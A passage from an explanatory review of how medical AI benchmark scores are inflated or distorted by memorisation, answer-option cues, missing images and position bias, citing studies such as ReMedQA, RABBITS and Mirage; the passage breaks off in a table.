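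A related test hides one answer option and asks the model to fill it in. Chen and colleagues, who made MedBullets, tried this with GPT-4 and Llama 3. The models succeeded at most 10% of the time on each of three medical datasets, and between 3% and 6% on MedQA. In an earlier experiment that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, GPT-4 recovered the hidden option in 57% of MMLU questions. Some missing options are easy to guess from the other three, so these rates don't measure memory directly. But MMLU also stood out in the completion test, and it seems to be more widely memorised than the exam-style medical benchmarks.

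### Rebuilding the question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the largest study of memorization in current medical models. They gave models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets in three forms: the question with its options, the question without its options, and the options alone. Removing the options lowered scores sharply. When given only the options, the model had to write the question they belonged to, a task the researchers call reconstruction. PubMedQA was unsuitable because all its questions have the same three options.

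The main analysis covers twelve models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers. The reconstruction prompt included the type of exam and an instruction to write a short question without invented patient details. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether the new question tested the same knowledge as the original. The judge was reliable on clear cases, accepting 119 of 120 full paraphrases of real questions and rejecting all 156 deliberately mismatched pairs.

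The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, rebuilt 26.8% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, rebuilt 9.3%. On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the scores were 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The table shows six of the models on the standard multiple-choice questions. The last column is the difference between a model's score on all questions and its score on those it could not rebuild.

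| Model | Questions rebuilt | Accuracy on rebuilt questions | Accuracy on the rest | Accuracy on all questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 26.8% | 94.0% | 88.0% | 89.6% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 93.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 0.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 17.9% | 92.8% | 84.6% | 86.1% | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15.5% | 87.2% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 1.8 |
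| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 74.5% | 61.6% | 62.8% | 1.2 |

The differences are small because the rebuilt questions are a minority. If a model scores 7.4 points higher on 27% of the questions, its total score is 0.27 × 7.4, or about 2 points, above its score on the remaining questions. This calculation combines the highest rebuilding rate with the average gap. Each model's own figures give between 0.9 and 1.8 points for all twelve models. Without the options, the gap is 14.5 points, and 0.27 × 14.5 gives about 4 points.

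The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) are about 1.8 times as high for rebuilt questions, with or without answer options. The gap in scores grows from 7.4 to 14.5 points when the options are missing, but this does not mean that memory matters twice as much, because the models already score so high with options that there is little room for a larger gap.

Each model both rebuilt and correctly answered between 6.9% and 25.2% of the questions. For every model, the largest group was the questions it answered correctly but could not rebuild, at 55.9% to 71.0%. Most correct answers therefore came without this sign that the model had seen the question before.

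### Recall or inference?

Models with higher accuracy also tended to rebuild more questions, with a correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the points lie on a straight line). This could be because the best models had memorised the most questions, or because better models are better at guessing a question from its options.

For example, someone who knows obstetrics will recognise the four options of the aneuploidy question from the first section as fetal ultrasound findings, and can guess that the question is about chromosomal abnormalities without having seen it before.

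Most of the successful reconstructions seem to be guesses of this kind. Nananukul and Kejriwal had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 review 120 of them in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that 107 could be inferred from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the reconstruction prompt had told the models to leave out patient details, which would most clearly show that a model had memorized the question.

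Differences in difficulty between questions are another likely cause of the 7.4-point gap. A question about a famous disease with typical options is easier both to answer and to rebuild. To remove this effect, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. If rebuilding a question reflected a useful memory of it, the models that could rebuild it should have answered it correctly more often than the others. Their odds of a correct answer were only 1.07 times those of the other models, a difference well within chance. The advantage on rebuilt questions therefore seems to come mostly from the questions themselves. However, this comparison would not detect memorisation if all twelve models had memorised a question equally well.

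The effect of memorisation could also be larger than 2 points. Models are trained to predict text in reading order, and a typical web page gives the stem first, then the options, then the answer. Training on that page gives a model practice in going from the stem to the answer, as the exam requires, but not from the options back to the stem. The model may therefore have memorised an answer without being able to reconstruct the question.

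If a model had memorised every answer in the test but could reconstruct only a random quarter of the questions, it would be equally accurate on the questions it could and could not reconstruct. The calculation would then put the effect of memory at zero, even though memory accounted for the whole score. Nothing suggests that current models are like this, but reconstruction alone could not rule it out.

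### Swapping the drug names

Another approach is to change the wording of a question without changing its medical content, which should lower the score of a model that relies on memorised text. To build the RABBITS dataset in 2024, Gallifant and colleagues replaced generic drug names with brand names, such as ibuprofen with Advil, in 378 MedQA and 348 MedMCQA questions. Two physicians checked the results and removed questions in which the new name was wrong or ambiguous.

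Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average. Llama 3 70B went from 76.6% to 69.7% and GPT-4o from 90.4% to 87.4%, but Gemini 1 Pro gained 4 points. The larger models could match brand and generic names, scoring over 97% when asked to do so directly. Some of the baseline scores look odd. GPT-3.5, for example, is listed at 97%, well above the much stronger GPT-4o.

Gallifant and colleagues suggest contamination as a source of this fragility, but their data fit that explanation poorly. MedQA had far more overlap with Dolma than MedMCQA did, yet accuracy fell less on MedQA. Llama 3 70B lost 2.4 points on MedQA and 11.5 on MedMCQA. They argue that heavy contamination may have protected the MedQA scores, which is possible if a model remembers a long case so well that one new word makes no difference. But then either a large or a small fall could be a sign of contamination, so the size of the fall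 would not measure it. A simpler explanation is that a drug name carries much more of the information in a 13-token question than in a long case description.

Brand names may also be harder for reasons unrelated to test questions. In Dolma, the median generic name appears 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times. Generic names also contain clues. The names of many beta blockers end in "-olol", and in Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), Olmo 3 seemed to rely on such word parts for 12–18% of the drugs tested. For another 51–59%, it showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge. A beta blocker's brand name, such as Tenormin for atenolol, lacks the ending. Replacing generic names with brand names could therefore lower accuracy by removing this clue, even for a model that had never seen the exam.

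The results for fine-tuned models are more suggestive. Gallifant and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine and that ranked above GPT-4 on a public leaderboard.

| Model | Original questions | Brand names | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 60% | 53% | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B, first tuned version | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B, second tuned version | 85% | 70% | 15 |
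| Llama 3 70B, untuned | 77% | 70% | 7 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned version | 75% | 66% | 9 |

The two small tuned models lost about twice as much as the model they were built on. This would make sense if fine-tuning had taught them the wording of these questions or of very similar ones. They had also learned something that still helped after the swap, because the better one led the untuned model by 17 points, down from 25. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the leaderboard they topped is a poor guide to current models. But the pattern is a reason to be cautious when a small medical model suddenly outscores much larger general ones.

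### Exams newer than the model

A more direct test is to compare a model's scores on old exam questions with its scores on new ones it cannot have seen. Lasik and colleagues did this with the English versions of the LEK and its dental counterpart, the LDEK, using editions up to 2026. If contamination explained the high scores, accuracy should drop for exams held after a model's training ended. They found no consistent drop. Scores on the 2025 exams were often close to the average for 2020–2024, and scores on the 2026 exams were not unusual.

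They also asked six models to pick the original wording of an exam question from among altered versions. The results of this quiz give an estimated range for the share of questions each model has seen. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was 17.5–18% for the 2015 exams and 13.5–18% for the 2026 exams. For Qwen3.5-35B, it was about 9% for 2015 and 10% for 2026.

Meta released Llama 3.3 in 2024, so the model cannot have read the 2026 exams, but the quiz gave similar estimates for 2015 and 2026. Polish exams reuse old questions, which may explain part of the 2026 estimate. The rest is probably error in the method, for example because the original wording sounds more natural than the altered versions. Either way, an estimate of 18% for the 2015 exams is not good evidence that the model had memorised them.

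Lasik and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of contamination, and note that the levels they measured are much smaller than the losses models suffered when the question format changed. Their results are evidence against a large effect on these exams. However, each edition has at most 200 questions, so a score of 85% has a sampling error of about 5 points in either direction, and editions also differ in difficulty. An effect of one or two points, like the one in the reconstruction experiment, would not be visible. Detecting a 2-point difference at that accuracy would take roughly 2,500 old questions and 2,500 new ones of equal difficulty.

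## How do models answer when the question or the image is withheld?

Researchers also run partial-input tests on medical benchmarks, like those on SNLI and MedNLI, by withholding the question or the image. Without the question, current models choose the right option on medical exam questions about 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Without the image, they often keep more than half of their score on questions about medical images. These results do not show that a model ignores the question or image when it is provided.

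### What the options give away

Exam writers have long known that answer options can help a student guess. The right answer is often the longest, because its writer adds details to make it indisputable. Options containing "always" or "never" are usually wrong, since medicine has few rules without exceptions. Sometimes one option differs from the rest or does not fit the grammar of the stem. The options can also reveal the topic, as the four fetal ultrasound findings do in the aneuploidy question.

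Balepur and colleagues illustrate BenchMarker, their toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, with a question that contains several of these cues. It says that "this item" belongs in a recycling bin, and the options are used motor oil, a used soda can (the correct answer), used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. The singular "this item" makes the plates a less likely answer. A model that gets only the options cannot use that cue, but it may still choose the can because it is the only drink. It may also infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three options are hard to recycle, and choose the can for that reason.

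Picking the only drink is a shallow cue that would work just as well if the question were about something else. A model that infers the hidden question has to know something about recycling, which is what the item tests, so Balepur and colleagues consider this kind of success much less of a problem.

### Separating shallow cues from inference

To tell the two apart, BenchMarker gives the options to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model picks an answer and then guesses the question. A language model acting as judge compares the guessed question with the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models pick the right option by majority vote and the guessed question does not match. A model that chose the soda can and guessed "Which can you drink?" would have used a shortcut. With GPT-5 as the judge, the verdicts on matching questions agreed with those of human annotators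 82% of the time. Always answering "no shortcut" would have agreed 64% of the time.

On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the models solved 83% of the items from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. On MMLU, 9% counted as shortcuts. The MMLU items with shortcuts were not easier when models saw the whole question: ten models averaged 76% on them and 80% on the rest.

One weakness of this method is that a model writes its guessed question after choosing an answer, so the question may not reflect how it chose. A model that has memorized the item from training can also reproduce the real question, and BenchMarker would then report no shortcut, although it checks for online copies separately. The audit also did not focus on medicine, where options are often closely related diagnoses or drugs and the hidden question may be harder to guess.

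### Questions about an invented organ

Griot and colleagues tested what models can do when neither memory nor specific medical knowledge can help. A physician invented an organ, the Glianorex, and wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this description into a textbook of about 35,000 words. Between them, they wrote 488 four-option questions about the textbooks and translated them into French.

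Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 64% across the two languages. Two physicians each answered a sample of 100 such questions in English, and each scored 27%, about what random guessing would give. They reported that the invented terms had left them guessing.

One of the French questions shows how a model could do better than that. It describes a man with disturbed sleep and asks for the diagnostic method, the hormone involved and a possible treatment. In translation, and slightly shortened, the options are:

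| Option | Method | Hormone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C-ELIS | Nocturnin | drugs that target Nocturnin |
| B | synaptic electrovalence tests | Somnolabilin | lifestyle changes |
| C (key) | C-ELIS | Somnolabilin | drugs that target Somnolabilin |
| D | sleep recordings | Nocturnin | chronotherapy |

Question writers often make distractors by changing parts of the right answer, so the right answer tends to share parts with several other options. Here, A and C have the same method and the same kind of treatment, and each shares its hormone with one other option. B and D each share only a hormone with another option. A test-taker who knows this habit can drop B and D, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. The stem also mentions a high level of Somnolabilin, which makes C a reasonable choice even for someone who doesn't know what Somnolabilin is.

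Griot and colleagues measured how much the answer options contribute across the whole test by giving DeepSeek-V3 the options without the questions. Its accuracy fell from 70.1% to 46.5%, so it kept about half of its margin over chance. Asking the model to reason step by step made little difference, with or without the questions.

The other half of the margin must come from the stems, where ordinary medical knowledge can help even though the organ is invented. In one English question, the patient works night shifts, drinks alcohol, gets little exercise and eats food low in micronutrients. The correct option includes a plan to realign his body clock, abstinence from alcohol, an exercise programme and a supplement. A reader can match these to the patient without knowing about the made-up disease.

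This correct option is also the longest of the four, but length does not seem to explain the overall result. Griot and colleagues found no significant difference in length between the options DeepSeek-V3 chose and those it rejected. Some of the model's written reasoning mentioned test-taking rules, such as a preference for "highly specific answers" when the other choices are generic. Other explanations used facts about real autoimmune diseases or included made-up facts about the organ. Such explanations are only a rough guide to how a model chose, since it can write a plausible reason for an answer it reached another way.

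Language models wrote these questions and may have left cues that human exam writers do not. If each model had its own recognisable style, GPT-4 Turbo should have done best on the questions it wrote. In English, it scored 65% on its own questions and 69% on Claude's. All fourteen models together averaged 67% on GPT-4 Turbo's English questions and 64% on Claude's. The results therefore do not depend on the quirks of one writer. But comparing the two writers would not reveal a habit they share, such as building distractors by recombining parts of the right answer. Questions written by people are a better test of whether such cues affect the scores.

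### Real exams without their questions

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B only the answer options from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. The models scored around 40% on MedQA and MedMCQA and around 50% on MMLU, where two of them passed 50%. People wrote these exams, so the cues in them cannot all come from language models. However, the models' answers often changed when the researchers altered the format of the options.

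On real exams, a model may recognise a question's options from its training text. MMLU, which had the highest options-only scores, also seems to be the most widely memorised of these tests. Memory cannot explain the scores on the Glianorex questions, and the habits of language models cannot explain those on the real exams. Since models score well above chance on both, neither explanation is likely to explain all of the results. The effect is not specific to medicine. Lasik and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models given only the options beat the baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points.

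Inferring the hidden question could explain a large part of the ReMedQA scores. In the reconstruction experiment in the previous section, the best model rebuilt 26.8% of medical exam questions from their options and answered 94% of those correctly when it saw the full question. A model that did equally well on such questions from the options alone and guessed at random on the rest would score 0.268 × 94 + 0.732 × 25, or about 43%. That is close to what Cocchieri and colleagues found on MedQA. The two studies used different models and selections of questions, so the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a model could score in the low forties without using shallow cues.

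An options-only score of 40% also does not mean that cues supply 40 points of a normal score. They can add marks only on questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. Take a strong model that knows the answers to 90% of the questions. With random guesses on the rest, it would score 92.5%. If cues let it get 40% of the rest right, it would score 94%, a gain of 1.5 points. A weak model that knows only 40% of the answers would go from 55% to 64%, a gain of 9 points. Cues of this kind would make the weak model look closer to the strong one than it is. (The example assumes that cues work equally well on the questions a model does not know, which is probably generous.)

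Editing the options measures the effect of a particular cue more directly. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 306 questions about medical images in which the right option was clearly longer or more specific than the others. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove the difference without changing the stem, image or right answer. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average across 17 model configurations. They also tested two other sets of 101 questions each. Removing absolute or otherwise conspicuous wording from the wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in one set, and evening out phrases about location or direction lowered it by 4.8 points in the other.

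Some of these losses may have occurred because rewriting made the distractors more plausible. After the length edits, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. A preference for long options would produce this pattern, but so would more plausible distractors. Human reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled length edits medically valid.

The effect on a whole benchmark could be small. The 306 questions are about 4% of the 7,706 in the audit. If no others had the length cue, removing it would lower the total score by only about 0.3 points. Other questions may well have it, so 0.3 points is a minimum, assuming that the edits measure the effect correctly.

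### Answers about missing images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text, and researchers can test them by asking about an image without attaching it. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models 200 such questions, 10 in each of 20 categories. On average, each model described the missing image with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and both listed structures as evidence. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented image a mirage.

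They then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, and divided the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

This ratio includes lucky guesses, so it can be high even when a model gets nothing useful from the text. VQA-RAD, one of the medical benchmarks, consists here of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. A model that scored 70% with the images and 50% by guessing without them would have a ratio of 71%, even though the text gave it no help.

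Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on two medical and scientific benchmarks with five answer options (A to E). The table shows these counts as percentages. The last column shows the ratio of the two scores after subtracting the 20% expected by chance from each.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Ratio above chance |
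|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

All three models beat chance without images, so both tests contain usable clues in the text. But the share of the score that remains without images varies widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them. Its ratios are far below the reported average and conflict with the same paper's statement that, for every model and benchmark, the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, the counts give Gemini 3 Pro 32 points without images and a gain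 of 37.

The prompts told the models to base their answers on the image and, for the multiple-choice tests, to select exactly one option. A model that follows these instructions has to guess, so its answer does not show that it would fail to notice a missing image in normal use.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model to exploit the text. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, the model outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model was about nine months older than the benchmark, so its pretraining data is unlikely to have included the questions.

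The result is strong evidence that ReXVQA questions contain patterns that predict the answers. But the small text-only model, like the MedNLI classifiers, had trained on labelled examples from the same dataset. The radiologists had not, and a general model that has never trained on ReXVQA may not have learned the patterns either. The text-only model's score therefore shows that a model can do this well without the images, but it doesn't establish that other models reach their scores the same way.

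Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to take its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they asked the same questions as if the image were there. They think a model draws on hidden patterns when it answers as if it has an image, but not when it is told to guess. A simpler explanation may be that the word "guess" makes it more cautious or less thorough. Either way, the result of a partial-input test depends on its wording, and developers who screen out questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that it could answer without the image.

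Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. The model may have learned something about the dataset, such as its typical answers, or seen some of its questions. Naming the dataset had almost no effect in the previous section's text-completion test, but that test measured whether models could recite questions, not answer them.

### Questions that need the image

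A question about a medical image often includes a case history, and a good doctor might guess the diagnosis from that alone, using medical knowledge but not image reading. To measure how much the text contributes, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from two sets of medical journal questions. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from JAMA, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 from the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Clinicians who reviewed both sets judged that the JAMA questions could mostly be answered from the text.

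Gu and colleagues then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Many of the stems are little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each question has five options, so a model without the image should score about 20% by guessing.

| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
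| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

Four models did much better than chance. With 175 questions, the sampling error is about ±7 points, too little to explain the gap. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer without the image, and the scoring counted each refusal as an error. Refusing was arguably the best response to an unanswerable question, but it gave GPT-4o the lowest score. Much of GPT-4o's 43-point loss came from these refusals, though it could be mistaken for a sign of exceptional reliance on images.

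To find out where the other models' clues came from, Gu and colleagues replaced the distractors one by one with irrelevant options from other questions. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell step by step from 37.7% to 20%, which is chance. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because the image makes irrelevant distractors easy to rule out. The fall suggests that the clue was in how the right answer related to its original distractors. If GPT-5 had favoured well-known diagnoses, for example, it should have kept some advantage with the new distractors. The fall could also mean that GPT-5 had memorised the complete set of options, since the journal's questions are online.

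Another variant replaced one distractor with "Unknown", a sensible choice without the image. But GPT-5's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, and two other models gained almost 9 points. A model that never chooses "Unknown" guesses from four options instead of five, which raises chance accuracy from 20% to 25%. Most of the models seem to have found the new option easy to eliminate. o3 was the exception, losing about 3 points, although Gu and colleagues describe the gain as consistent across models.

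### Withholding each part in turn

Wang and colleagues compared four versions of the same questions from six medical image benchmarks. The figures are averages over 13 configurations of open models.

| What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Without the image, the models kept 86% of their full score. With only the answer options, they scored 29.7%, modestly above chance. Chance varies with the number of options and is around 20% on several of the benchmarks. Most of the score without images came from the question text, which includes legitimate clinical information as well as any cues.

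The table also has evidence that the models use the images. Adding the image raised their accuracy by 14 points when they had only the options, but by less than 9 points when they already had the question text. An image adds less when the text is already enough to find the answer, so a small drop in accuracy after removing the image can mean that the image and text contain some of the same information.

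As with ReXVQA, training on the data reveals more of the patterns. Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to predict answers from the options and from data such as the options' lengths and the name of the source. It scored 57.8% on one of the six benchmarks, MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, and 51.7% on the JAMA questions, where chance is about 25%. These scores indicate how many cues a benchmark contains, but a model that has not trained on its questions will not find all of them.

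Smaller models often benefit much less from the text. *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) tested several models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters on four-option questions. Without images, Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 53.9% to 36.5%, and two others fell to 21.9%, slightly below chance. The paper attributes this to a tendency to choose the answer position that is most often correct. *OpenMedReason* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which replacing every image with a blank one lowered accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested.

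*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes four medical image benchmarks as containing very little that models can solve from text alone. One of them, VQA-RAD, also appears in *Mirage*. The disagreement may come from the models, which had only 7 billion parameters, from the small samples of 100 questions per benchmark, or from the high chance level of the yes-or-no version. Researchers therefore cannot generalize a high score without images from one model, benchmark and prompt to medical image questions in general.

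### Changing the image

Researchers can test whether a model uses an image it is given by changing the image and keeping the text the same. Gu and colleagues did this with 40 NEJM questions, replacing each image with one that made a distractor the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they describe as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers.

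These results show that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its earlier answers. Since 83.3% of those matched the old key, at most 16.7% could have matched the new one. It scored 51.7%, so it must have changed many answers to follow the new images. The drop from 83.3% to 51.7% could come from brittle associations, memory of the original questions, or new images that were harder to read.

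In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind, asking eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% and beat two of the five vision-language models, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral Small 4 (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions in which the finding was always present, because it usually answered "yes". A program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on those questions.

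For the questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers then swapped each X-ray for another patient's. A model that uses the image should keep its answer if the new patient also has the finding and change it if not. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral Small 4 changed its correct answers about equally often whether or not the finding stayed the same. The other three vision-language models changed theirs more often when the finding differed. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, changed 26% of its correct answers when the finding stayed the same and 48% when it did not.

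With no image, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to 64% of the questions that it had answered correctly with the X-ray. The swaps show that X-rays still affect its answers, but that its reading of them is limited. When the finding was reversed, it changed fewer than half of its correct answers, while a perfect reader would have changed all of them.

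## What happens to accuracy when the answer options are changed or removed?

Reordering or relabelling the options of an exam question doesn't change its medical content, so a model that knows the answer should still find it. Strong models usually lose less than ten points of accuracy. Results vary far more when researchers remove the options. The same model lost 4 points in one study and 27 in another, probably in large part because the two teams graded the replies differently.

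### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its letter. Researchers measure it by asking the same question several times with the options in different orders. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) moves the right answer through every position. *Maya a1* (2026) rotates the whole list, so that each option appears once in each place. With four options, a model that always answers "A" scores 100% when the right answer comes first and 0% in the other three orders, an average of 25%.

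A model's average accuracy can stay the same even when reordering the answer options changes its answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions, getting questions 1 to 8 right with the options in one order and questions 3 to 10 right with them in another. It scores 80% both times, but its answers to four questions have changed. The share of questions with a changed answer, here 40%, is called the flip rate.

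In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's family of open medical models, on the MedMCQA development set. They compared how often the 4-billion-parameter version chose each answer letter with how often that letter was correct.

| Letter | Share of correct answers | Share of MedGemma's answers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32.2% | 45.9% | +13.7 |
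| B | 25.1% | 22.1% | −3.0 |
| C | 21.4% | 17.8% | −3.6 |
| D | 21.3% | 14.2% | −7.1 |

Their measure of position bias is the average absolute value of the four differences. This formula gives about 0.07, but they report 0.137, twice as much. A is also overrepresented in the answer key, where it is correct for 32.2% of the questions. When the prompt included three worked examples, MedGemma chose A for 76% of the questions and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 35.7%, not far above the 32.2% it would have scored by always choosing A.

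Voting over several option orders can cancel some of this bias. Sadanandan and Behzadan asked 1,000 of the questions with the options in four different orders, matched each letter to its option, and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose from an average of 45.1% for a single order to 49.0%. The gain over ordinary testing is less certain, because MedGemma had scored 47.6% on the full set in the published order. That order may have helped it, since the model tends to choose A and A is correct more often than the other letters.

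Sadanandan and Behzadan also report that MedGemma changed its answer 59.1% of the time after the options were reordered, and that accuracy fell by up to 27.4 points. Both figures are doubtful. When they shifted every option by one place, accuracy was 20.2%, which is worse than random guessing. Yet in the voting test the same model averaged 45.1%, and its accuracy varied little across orders. A scoring error could explain the conflict. If the program compared the new letters with the old answer key, it would have marked correct answers wrong whenever the correct option had moved. Swapping only the wrong options would then not lower accuracy, and the paper's results table shows no drop in that case.

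Some of the flips are real. In a question about the arteries of the nose, MedGemma correctly chose B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. After that artery moved to A, the model still answered B, which was now a different artery.

The grading method may have caused part of the preference for A. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, MedGemma's share of A answers rose to 52.3%. But the replies were cut off at 256 tokens, and the grading program took the first valid letter as the answer. A reply that discusses the options in order mentions A first, and in one of the paper's examples, a reply that breaks off during option B is counted as an A. When the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the four letters instead of grading a written reply, accuracy rose to 51.8% and the bias almost disappeared. Nananukul and Kejriwal got 73.0% from the same model on 1,000 questions from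 this set, so the low scores here are probably due in large part to the set-up.

The wording of the prompt can also bias models towards a particular letter. In an earlier evaluation on Polish medical exams, the prompt included the sample reply "Correct answer is B". Lasik and colleagues found that models favoured the letter in the sample. They removed the sample reply and, where possible, restricted the models to valid answers. With these changes, the average score of PLLuM-70B, a Polish model, rose from 39.4% to 57.1%. It had been well behind Bielik-11B, a smaller Polish model, and was now slightly ahead. The score of the best model in the study changed by less than one percentage point.

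Position bias is hard to detect in very accurate models. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four commercial models that could detect it only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, a model answers nearly every question correctly regardless of the order of the options, so few answers change. The leading models are now at the upper edge of this range on MedQA but well inside it on MedMCQA.

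### Right in every version

Cocchieri and colleagues built ReMedQA to measure whether a model's answers survive several changes at once. Each question has seven versions:

- the original
- one with the right answer always at D
- one without letters
- one with Roman numerals
- one that asks for the three wrong options
- one that replaces the right answer with "None of the provided options"
- one with no options at all

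ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every version. ReCon is the share that it answers the same way in every version, right or wrong. An invented example with three questions shows how a model can have high accuracy but low ReAcc.

| Question | Correct answers | Right in every version | Same answer in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 7 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 6 of 7 | no | no |
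| 3 | 6 of 7 | no | no |

The model answers 19 of 21 correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, but its ReAcc and ReCon are both 33%. If it had instead given the same wrong answer to question 3 in all seven versions, accuracy would fall to 62% and ReCon would rise to 67%, while ReAcc would stay at 33%.

GPT-5-mini did best of the eleven models Cocchieri and colleagues tested. It averaged 84.4% accuracy over the seven versions, with a ReAcc of 58.0% and a ReCon of 62.8%. MedGemma 4B scored 52.1%, 3.3% and 6.2% on the same three measures. Medical fine-tuning raised ReAcc for one of three small models and lowered it for the other two.

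A model's ReAcc cannot be higher than its lowest score on any version. GPT-5-mini's lowest score was 64.1%, on the version with no right answer among the options. It scored between 80.8% and 90.6% on the five multiple-choice versions that kept a right answer. Its low ReAcc therefore reflects difficulty recognising that every listed answer is wrong more than difficulty with reordered or relabelled options. A later section covers questions with no right answer listed.

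Chance variation also lowers both measures. Reasoning models generate words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Because Cocchieri and colleagues ran each version once, their figures mix this variation with the effect of the format.

Picking out the three wrong options from four takes the same medical knowledge as picking out the right one. Yet three small medical models scored roughly 15 to 24 points lower on the version that asks for the wrong options than on the original. They must have had trouble with the instruction, so a lower score on a changed question does not necessarily show a lack of medical knowledge.

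### Altered questions from Polish exams

Lasik and colleagues tested 21 models on five Polish exams, two of them also in English. Their four kinds of structural change together covered 68% of about 38,000 questions.

1. Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 2" or "all of the above". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model has to list all the true statements.
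2. Some questions have an option such as "answers A and B are correct". The altered version drops that option and asks for every correct answer.
3. In other questions, "none of the answers is correct" replaces the right answer.
4. Questions that make sense without options lose them, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grades the written replies.

The accuracy of the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, fell by 28.4 points in English and 31 in Polish. These figures combine the first three changes, and the largest falls came from replacing the right answer. The table shows the model's simple averages across exams for the two changes that keep the right answers.

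| Change | Language | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing all true statements | English | 73.3% | 50.5% | 22.9 |
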